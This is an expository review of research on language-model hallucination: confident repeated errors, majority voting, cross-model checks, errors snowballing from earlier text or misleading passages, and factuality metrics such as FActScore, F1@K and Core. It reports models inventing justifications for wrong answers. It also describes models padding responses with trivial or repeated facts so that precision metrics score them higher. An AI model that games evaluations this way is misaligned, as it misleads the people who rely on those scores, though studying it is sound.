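A model might repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain. They first had a model answer each question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers exactly matched the reference, they counted the model as knowing the answer.

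They then asked the model the same question in a different setting. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate typos, a weak student called Bob is taking a hard test that he only needs to pass. If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as an error despite knowledge.

Finally, they measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer using the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the cutoff.

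The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be truthful. The three main models could correctly answer about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries. With the new prompts, they got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the first prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. The new prompt also had different example questions, so the instruction may not have caused the change.

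Six correct answers may not prove that a model knows something, so the researchers tested their classification with steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model answered. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the classification, although steering left most of the errors on known questions uncorrected.

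In HACK, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge were classed as certain. But an answer can count as certain without appearing in every sample. For one Mistral model in the first study, the cutoff was a first-token probability of 0.5, and an answer with that probability would appear in only about half of the samples at a temperature of 1.

These errors also differ from self-consistent ones in that the model gives the right answer under another prompt. Asking again in different words could therefore expose them even if repeating the same prompt didn't. Still, high-certainty errors tended to persist across prompts. When certainty was measured by token probability, Mistral's sets of high-certainty errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 41% across different prompts, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

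### The same model with reasoning on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting turns this off. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi used this setting to test whether reasoning makes errors more repetitive. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so differences in training can't explain any difference in errors between them.

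The full study has 74,944 samples from eight model configurations, four of which use Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each configuration answered each of 1,171 problems eight times. The problems came from three sets of competition mathematics, including MATH-500, and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them match:

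C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them give the particular answer a. Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and three of these are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. They form ten pairs, of which three match, so C is 0.3.

Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten combinations of model size and problem set. On MATH-500, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32B model. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the 8B model.

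However, the two averages cover different problems, because reasoning also makes a model more accurate. On MATH-500, the 8B model made two or more errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it, and those 25 may have had especially tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. Nine of the ten combinations had enough of these problems, and matching errors were more common with reasoning in all nine. The median increase was 0.124, close to the 0.133 in the original comparison.

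This should make majority voting (sampling several answers and returning the most common one) less useful, because voting works best when the wrong answers are scattered. But the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote only when fewer than half of the samples are right, and reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would make, in both the reasoning and non-reasoning configurations.

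On problems that a model mostly got wrong, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for non-reasoning models. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could explain it.

The result may not apply to biographies. A model can make the same reasoning mistake each time it works through a mathematics problem, but recalling where someone grew up takes little reasoning.

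### Agreement without accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how well agreement among repeated answers to the same question predicts accuracy. It uses 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 50 samples per question. In all 12 comparisons, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

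The correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest model, on GPQA Diamond. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Overall, the two models' majority answers were about equally accurate, at 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. These figures imply that when agreement was below 80%, about 65% of GPT-4.1's majority answers and 68% of mini's were wrong. High agreement was therefore a much better sign of accuracy for mini than for GPT-4.1.

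Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, the accuracy of mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%. The majority answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, which would make agreement look worse than it is.

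Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to examine why wrong samples agree. For each set of 50 samples, they used other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. In GPT-4.1 runs with a wrong majority, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models that followed one fixed procedure, the simulations reproduced essentially all of it.

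Most of the agreement therefore reflects a stable preference for one wrong answer on each question. The unexplained remainder for GPT-4.1 may arise because participants wrote their own prompts. A simulation in which the preferences varied between runs more than accounted for this remainder.

If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, taking more samples makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. The wrong answer wins a vote of five samples about 68% of the time, and a vote of 51 samples about 93% of the time.

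*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves when agreement would be enough to guarantee a right answer. If no single wrong answer ever has more than half of the total probability of wrong answers, any answer with a probability above one half must be right. If one wrong answer can have all of that total, no level of agreement guarantees a right answer. When the models in the paper's experiments gave a wrong answer the highest probability, that answer typically had about 67% to 75% of the total. Estimating this share requires questions with known answers, so agreement alone can't guarantee that an answer is right.

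### Whether other models make the same mistake

Comparing two models can expose a repeated error only if they don't both make it. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Llama is five times larger, so the low overlap may partly reflect its greater knowledge.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve their probe. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's internal states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

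Larger second models helped more. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. But the probe on the 70B model's states alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model check the answer rather than from combining the two.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't require labelled answers for training. A second model processes the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token. Low probabilities suggest an error.

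Other experiments also found that repeated errors differ between models. Darshan and colleagues asked LLaDA and Dream questions, and both models failed on 347 of them. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of these, but Dream repeated its own on only 67 of those 248. In HACK, Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors on questions that both models could answer, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of errors.

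Ding's results are less encouraging. On 46 GPQA Diamond questions, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 14 such cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 6 of 12. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce matches in 27% to 38% of cases. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models were wrong on six of the questions.

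These results are compatible with the 9.6% overlap because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right. A second model can correct many of the first one's errors and still tend to choose the same wrong answer when it fails.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers several AI agents that judge whether items are relevant, all using the same representation of each item. If items with a given representation are relevant 70% of the time, any rule for combining the agents' judgements will be wrong about them at least 30% of the time, regardless of how many agents there are and even if they all agree.

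### Possible causes in training

Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. Kalai and colleagues explain false statements in general by the rarity of some facts and by scoring that rewards guessing, and these explanations could also be relevant here.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) attributes repeated errors to falsehoods that are common in the training text, and errors that change with the prompt to guessing. But a common falsehood needn't make a model give the same answer every time. Suppose 80% of the passages about Android's announcement gave the wrong month, the rest gave the right one, and the model learned to match those shares. Ten samples would all give the wrong month only about 11% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 55% of the time at 0.5.

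Chauhan tested a related prediction, that errors about popular subjects should be repeated and probable. For 45 questions about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, 53% to 87% of the answers from three models were repeated and probable. This is weak support, because the percentages appear to include right answers, which would also be repeated and probable for famous people. If misconceptions are the main cause, models trained on similar web text should also share errors. The matching wrong options in Ding's experiment fit this prediction, but the low overlap in Tan and colleagues' experiment fits it less well. Changing the training text would be a more direct test, but none of these experiments did that.

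Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts many errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text, but it doesn't predict whether a model will repeat the same error. They treat a model as a classifier that accepts every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. A model that gives a new wrong date each time it is asked for someone's birthday and one that always gives the same wrong date could both satisfy this bound.

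*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) associates missing knowledge with varied answers, and the three guesses at Kalai's birthday fit this. In Chauhan's tests on 115 questions about obscure subjects, varied and improbable answers were the largest group for every model, at 38% to 50%. But for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 30% of the answers were repeated and probable. Chauhan explains that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may default to a common answer, such as "politician", and give it every time. The repeated answer that Masahito Noto plays baseball may be a similar default. Rare facts should therefore produce varied errors when many guesses are equally plausible, as with birthdays, and repeated errors when one guess is clearly more plausible than the rest.

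Scoring that rewards guessing explains why a model answers instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. This fits Chauhan's finding that three models invented answers to 88% to 93% of a set of unanswerable questions.

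Such scoring favours always giving the most probable answer, so we should expect repeated errors when one guess is more probable than the rest. If all the guesses are equally probable, repeating one scores no higher than varying them. On the unanswerable questions, 62% of Llama 3 8B's answers were repeated and probable, and 27% were probable but varied. We can learn little about repetition from the other two models' results, because the measure of agreement Chauhan used for them gave every question the same score.

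Kalai and colleagues propose changing benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty. This would probably reduce repeated errors less than scattered ones. If a wrong answer lost one point, a model would score highest by answering only when its chance of being right was above 50%. A model that spread its probability over many possible dates for someone's birthday would then decline to answer, but one that gave "June 2007" a probability of 99% would still answer.

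Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, could explain repeated errors if it narrows the range of outputs. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of the errors the base Mistral model made despite knowing the answer had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of such errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 also fit this explanation, although Ding doesn't identify their cause.

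*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares several kinds of distillation, used here for post-training, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. When the majority answer was wrong, the kind of distillation affected how often the samples strongly agreed on it. The paper suggests that keeping plausible alternatives available during training may make agreement a better sign of correctness.

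However, narrowing can't be the whole explanation. Althoubi changed how often errors matched without changing the weights, though post-training had taught the model both modes. Post-training can also remove repeated errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The causes may work together, with the training text determining which wrong answer a model prefers, and post-training and temperature determining how often it gives that answer.

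### Agreement still predicts correctness on average

Agreement is still useful. All 12 of Ding's correlations were positive, and in Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other problem sets. Ding also simulated a system that stops sampling once the answers agree. It used 60% fewer samples on average than a fixed 50 per question, with the same error rate.

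A score can have a good overall AUROC and still fail completely on repeated errors, because the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77% of errors were ghosts, on which disagreement had an AUROC of 0.51, and 23% were flickering, on which it had 0.96. The weighted average is 0.61, matching the overall figure Darshan and colleagues report. If only a quarter of the errors had been ghosts, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.85, even though disagreement would have been no better at detecting ghosts.

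Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share of the errors in stronger models. If this holds generally, the average should get worse as models improve. Chauhan's results on TriviaQA fit this. The best agreement-based score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether a user can rely on agreement also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its samples are unanimous for 850 of the correct answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers are then wrong, compared with about 55% of the varied ones, so agreement is a useful guide. But a user who checked only the varied answers would miss 40 of the 100 errors.

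## Experiments on errors carried over from the surrounding text

A model can also repeat a false claim because of the text before it. Each token depends on that text, so an early mistake influences every later word. Suppose a biography of Ines Halvorsen, the invented chemist, begins by calling her an architect. The most likely continuation names a firm and some buildings, since a sudden turn to polymers would read oddly, so the biography ends up coherent but almost entirely false.

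This also makes agreement between samples misleading. Suppose a model calls Halvorsen an architect in 60% of its sampled biographies, and 90% of those add that she won an architecture prize. The prize then appears in 54% of the samples, so its support score is about 0.54. But those samples aren't separate evidence for the prize, since the model mentions it only after getting her profession wrong.

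### Justifying a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of question, with 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%, and both models justified every wrong answer they gave.

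For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked about their own false justifications separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. But the correct reply to these questions was always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have produced high rejection rates.

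Zhang and colleagues argue that these models can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces the first word. Once that word is in the text, the model writes an explanation to match. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. In the answers that were still wrong, a false step in the reasoning often led to others. Current models usually reason before answering such questions, but they can still build on a false step.

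### Chains of false claims

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same pattern in long responses from open models. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of claims that followed a true claim were false. Claims that followed a false claim were 1.08 times as likely to be false, which implies a rate of about 80%. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the rate after a true claim was 29% and the ratio was 1.71, which implies a rate of about 50% after a false claim.

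The ratio exaggerates the effect of size, because a rate of 74% can't rise by a factor of more than 1.35. Still, the difference in percentage points also grew with size, from about 6 to 21. The larger models were more accurate throughout. On one set of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from roughly 11% at the start of a response to 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to 72%.

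False claims could also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. Chakrabarti found the same pattern among responses that contained both true and false claims, which rules out the explanation that some subjects are wholly easy and others wholly hard. But a model may know someone's career well and their childhood badly, so errors could still cluster without causing each other.

Amit and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by editing a model's earlier output and having it generate the next item again. They used the DNA task from SALT, in which each letter has a fixed complement, so an earlier mistake doesn't change the correct next letter. Inserting errors lowered accuracy on the next letter, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters.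 The length of the answer also reduced accuracy, but nearly all of that drop occurred within the first 67 letters. The experiment separates the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the subject, though writing complements is far simpler than recalling facts about a person's life.

Errors that follow other errors are also harder to detect. Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for false claims from four Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim in a run with those directly after it. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, which were almost four times as common. A detector that relies on high entropy would therefore work less well on the larger group. A Claude model with web search labeled the claims, and Chakrabarti did not have people check the labels.

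### Asking about a claim without the response in view

If a model makes a claim only because it fits the text before it, the model may answer differently when asked about the claim separately. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) use this idea in interrogative uncertainty quantification (*IUQ*). The model writes five responses to a prompt and splits each into claims. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim answers. It then answers each question three times, given the original prompt but not the response, and estimates from 0% to 100% how much the answers contradict the claim and the earlier claims in the response.

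The claim's faithfulness is one minus the average contradiction:

F(c) = 1 − average contradiction

"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the model's own separate answers, which may themselves be false.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of an Irish architect with the same name that included a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Three of the five samples supported the claim that Byrne is an architect, giving the claim a support score of 0.6. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated these answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory, which gives a faithfulness of 0.17.

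The first rating is odd, because "architect" agrees with the claim. A rating of 0% would have made the faithfulness 0.33. The separate questions showed that the model was unsure, but they did not reveal Byrne's actual profession, because none of the three answers was right.

One of the invented awards had a faithfulness score of 0.72, because someone can win several awards, so naming a different one is only weakly contradictory. But no other sample mentioned that award, so its support score was the lowest possible. Fan and colleagues therefore use both scores.

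The table gives average faithfulness for five models on biographies and on LongFact, which covers mostly well-known topics.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.816 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.700 | 0.954 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.697 | 0.919 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.679 | 0.911 |

All five contradicted themselves more on biographies, many of which concern little-known people.

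### The scoring formula

Fan and colleagues assume that a contradicted claim also casts doubt on the claims after it. They give the i-th claim a weight

W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i − j))

where the sum covers that claim and all earlier ones, and λ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. They then multiply the weight by the support score S to get what they call the uncertainty:

U(c) = S(c) × W(c)

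As printed, this second formula wrongly gives lower uncertainty to claims with less support. Suppose two claims each have a weight of 0.5. If all five samples support the first claim, its uncertainty is 0.5. If only the response containing the second claim supports it, its uncertainty is 0.1. If a response did not count as support for its own claims, the second claim's uncertainty would be 0.

In discussing the Byrne biography, Fan and colleagues write that low faithfulness reduces the support score. They probably meant a confidence score that rises with support and falls with contradiction, and that reading makes their results easier to explain.

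### How much the questions help

On claims from biographies, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 over six models, against 0.833 for the support score alone and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On LongFact, the figures were 0.740, 0.723 and 0.714. IUQ beat the support score for every model on both sets. Each set covered only 50 subjects, though, and claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so thousands of claims provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would.

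The experiment also compares the support score with claim-conditioned probability on the same claims. Across the five models where both methods could be used, the support score averaged 0.85 on biographies, against 0.65 for claim-conditioned probability. On LongFact, the support score averaged 0.73, against 0.53. In this test, the improvement justified collecting the extra samples.

Modelling how errors spread added little. Over the four models in this part of the study, the support score averaged 0.825 on biographies. Adding faithfulness, without modelling how errors spread to later claims, raised the average to 0.849. Modelling the spread as well raised it to 0.856, and nearly all of that second increase came from Gemma 3. When Fan and colleagues let contradictions accumulate without fading, the average fell to 0.812, below that of the support score alone.

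Fan and colleagues also tried comparing the separate answers with the claims that come later in the response, which can't have influenced the claim in question. On biographies, this version averaged 0.846 over six models, between the support score and the full method. They conclude that the direction matters, as expected if models generate false claims that fit what they have already written. But the reversed version also leaves out the claim itself, so it never checks whether an answer contradicts the claim that prompted the question, and this could explain the difference.

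Fan and colleagues report that the questions, answers and comparisons use about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method. Their baseline includes tokens spent checking claims against Wikipedia, which an ordinary user would not need. Without those tokens, the increase is about 81%.

Fan and colleagues also excluded responses in which the model declined to answer. If a model responds "I don't know who that is" in four samples and invents a biography in the fifth, the four refusals are a strong reason to doubt the biography, but the method discards them.

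### False text in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt can have the same effect as one the model wrote itself. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was. It answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training ended. When the prompt included the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump and gave the first token of that name a higher internal score than it had given "Joe".

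The main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets with supporting passages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading versions of the passages. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times under each of three conditions: with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. The share of right answers was often close to 100% with correct passages and often close to zero with misleading ones.

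Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. A measure based on the model's token scores showed low uncertainty in the wrong answers, often lower than when the model had been right, even though the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. This analysis covers only questions on which the misleading passage mostly succeeded, so it can't show how confident a model is when it resists one. The study also counted wrong answers without checking whether they matched each other, though answers copied from a single passage probably would.

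As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, their main probe had an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma 3 12B, against 0.55 for average token probability. On TriviaQA, the two were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.81. Neither dataset included the misleading passages, so these results don't establish that the probe can detect errors they cause.

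False text can also come from another model or from an earlier stage of the same task. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through four model-run stages that gradually turned a raw fact into part of an approved conclusion. The rate at which GPT-4o detected the false statements fell by 21 percentage points from the first stage to the last. When the same tools were used to check between stages instead of only at the end, the share of false statements that survived was 42 points lower.

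*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced errors in systems that search the web and write reports. For Google's Gemini and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. Some imbalance is expected even if early errors are no more harmful in themselves, because more steps follow them.

### True to the document, or true

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) study such systems in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it and factual if it is true. Suppose a retrieved document wrongly dates Halvorsen's 1978 prize to 1979. If the model repeats 1979, its claim is faithful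 but not factual. If it gives 1978, which it learned in training, its claim is factual but not faithful.

Their method, FRANQ, separates the two cases:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

If a claim is 90% likely to be faithful to the documents, and such claims are true 95% of the time when faithful and 40% of the time otherwise, it is about 90% likely to be true (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the documents are unreliable and only half of the faithful claims are true, the probability falls to 49%.

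Fadeeva and colleagues tested the effect of bad documents by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages for four sets of short questions. The table gives Llama 3B's prediction rejection ratios, where 0 is equal to chance.

| Score | Original passages | Half with false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the documents | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Model's probability without the documents | 0.25 | 0.41 |
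| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| FRANQ | 0.54 | 0.48 |

When the documents included false passages, their support for an answer no longer helped to show whether it was true, and the probability the model assigned to the answer without seeing them became more useful. Semantic entropy became only moderately less useful, perhaps because correct and false passages contradicted each other and made the answers vary. If every passage contained the same error and the model repeated it, all the samples would agree and the entropy would be zero.

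FRANQ outperformed semantic entropy only slightly in both cases, and FRANQ requires some labelled answers. For the false passages, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced one part of FRANQ with the model's probability without the documents, after finding that this worked best for those passages. A user who didn't know the documents were unreliable would have no reason to make that change.

### Changing the context on purpose

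Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether an answer survives a change of context that should make no difference. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, they put a sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" preceded a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sampled 30 responses with the original prompt and 30 with such sentences added, and computed

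cross-contextual consistency = 1 − D

where D is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1.

On all six question sets, this score predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated answers did, averaged over 16 models. Its AUROC was 0.823, against 0.792 for agreement, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.873 against 0.858 on biographies, which Wu and colleagues scored as whole responses. On high-school statistics, both did little better than guessing, at 0.597 and 0.577. On every set, rewording the questions worked less well than repeating them unchanged, possibly because rewording can change a question's meaning.

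The score is defined to measure whether the answers shift, not how widely they are spread. A model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays, with or without the extra sentence, should get a perfect score because its distribution doesn't change. In practice, two sets of 30 guesses would rarely contain the same dates, so the measured score would probably be lower. Some of the method's success may therefore come from ordinary variation between samples rather than the change of context.

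Wu and colleagues also found questions that the models answered badly but with stable answers. They call these questions "biased", and found a noticeable cluster of them in the statistics set. If a model learned in training that Google announced Android in June 2007, a harmless sentence about phones is unlikely to change its answer. Asking about the date separately, as IUQ does, would probably produce June again, and the claim would get a faithfulness of 1.

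## Tests of measures that count how much a response says

Suppose a model answers a question about Ines Halvorsen, the invented chemist, with "Ines Halvorsen was a person. She had a name. She did some things in her life." All three claims are true, so its factual precision is 100%. Nearly any other biography of her would entail them, so their support scores are close to 1. This response tells the reader almost nothing, but both measures would rank it above a detailed biography with one wrong date.

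### Counting true facts

FActScore, the measure from Min and colleagues, is factual precision averaged over a model's responses, leaving out prompts that the model declines to answer. If a response has S true claims and N false ones,

precision = S / (S + N)

Nothing in this formula rewards a response for containing more facts. Wei and colleagues tried to fix this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the LongFact prompts. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision with recall, which is normally the share of all relevant facts that a response includes. Nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question, so they choose a number K of true facts that a reader might want:

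recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response with no true facts scores zero. One biography of Halvorsen might make 10 claims, all true, while another might make 50, of which 40 are true.

| Measure | 10 true, none false | 40 true, 10 false |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1@64 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| F1@12 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Precision favours the short biography. F1@K favours the long one if K is 13 or more, and the short one if K is smaller.

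F1@K counts true facts without considering what they are worth, so 64 obvious truths about Halvorsen would get a perfect F1@64. Repetition can work as well. A model asked about Joe Biden could write "Biden is a human" ten times and get perfect factual precision, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out. (They are a different group from the Jiang and colleagues who developed graph-based scoring.)

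### What a claim adds to a guess

Their method, Core, gives each claim a weight based on how hard it would be to guess:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here H is a list of claims that are true of almost any subject of the same kind. For biographies, it has nine entries, including that the subject is a person, breathes and is famous. The probability comes from a model trained to estimate how likely one statement is given another. In practice, the model compares the claim with each entry separately and uses the highest probability.

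The software then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight such that no claim entails another. A minimum share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits the effect of mistakes in splitting sentences into claims. An ordinary fact-checker then labels the chosen claims, and the score is the share that are true.

Suppose a response makes three claims: that Halvorsen was a person, that she won a science prize, and that she won a national science prize in 1978. Given the obvious facts, their probabilities might be 1, 0.01 and 0.0002, so their weights are 0, 4.6 and 8.5. The third claim entails the second, so the software can keep only one of them, and it keeps the third. It also subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the first claim's weight negative and excludes that claim. If Halvorsen won the prize in 1979, two of the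 three claims are true and ordinary precision is two thirds, but the Core score is zero because the only claim kept is false.

Core can also stop a model from gaining credit by listing alternatives. If a response states that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of the two claims must be true. But their combination is impossible, so its weight is greater than the sum of theirs. If the list of claims includes the combination, Core selects it and the response scores zero.

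The weight differs from the information content of a response, which depends on how likely the model was to write those exact words. If a model is almost certain to write "She won a national science prize in 1978", the sentence has an information content near zero, but its Core weight is still 8.5. An odd wording such as "Halvorsen was a drawer of breath" has a high information content and a Core weight of about zero. Neither number indicates whether a claim is true. For example, the false claim that Halvorsen won her prize on the Moon would have a very large weight.

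The weights affect only which claims the software checks, since every chosen claim counts equally in the final score. A response with one specific true claim and a response with forty both get 100%. Core therefore removes the reward for padding but doesn't reward a response for saying more.

To test a measure that counts how much a response says, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write texts that either stated only obvious facts or repeated one easy fact in different words. The table gives the factual precision of Mistral's responses.

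| Subject | Core used | Ordinary responses | Obvious facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | No | 54% | 83% | 78% |
| Biographies | Yes | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| Culture and entertainment | No | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Culture and entertainment | Yes | 80% | 40% | 26% |
| Geography | No | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| Geography | Yes | 78% | 54% | 33% |
| Medicine | No | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Medicine | Yes | 71% | 4% | 2% |

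GPT-2's biographies made of obvious facts scored 82% without Core, far above Mistral's ordinary biographies, but less than 1% with it. In another test, the researchers made about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies false and then added padding. Without Core, enough padding gave the altered biographies higher precision than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

The tests favor the method. The padding examples the researchers wrote for training include statements that a person exists and can breathe, and both facts are on Core's list for biographies. A model could instead pad its text with easy facts not on the list, and the obvious geography texts still scored 54%. The researchers also didn't ask people which responses were informative, so the drop from 83% to 71% for ordinary medical answers may mean that Core removed padding or that it discarded useful claims.

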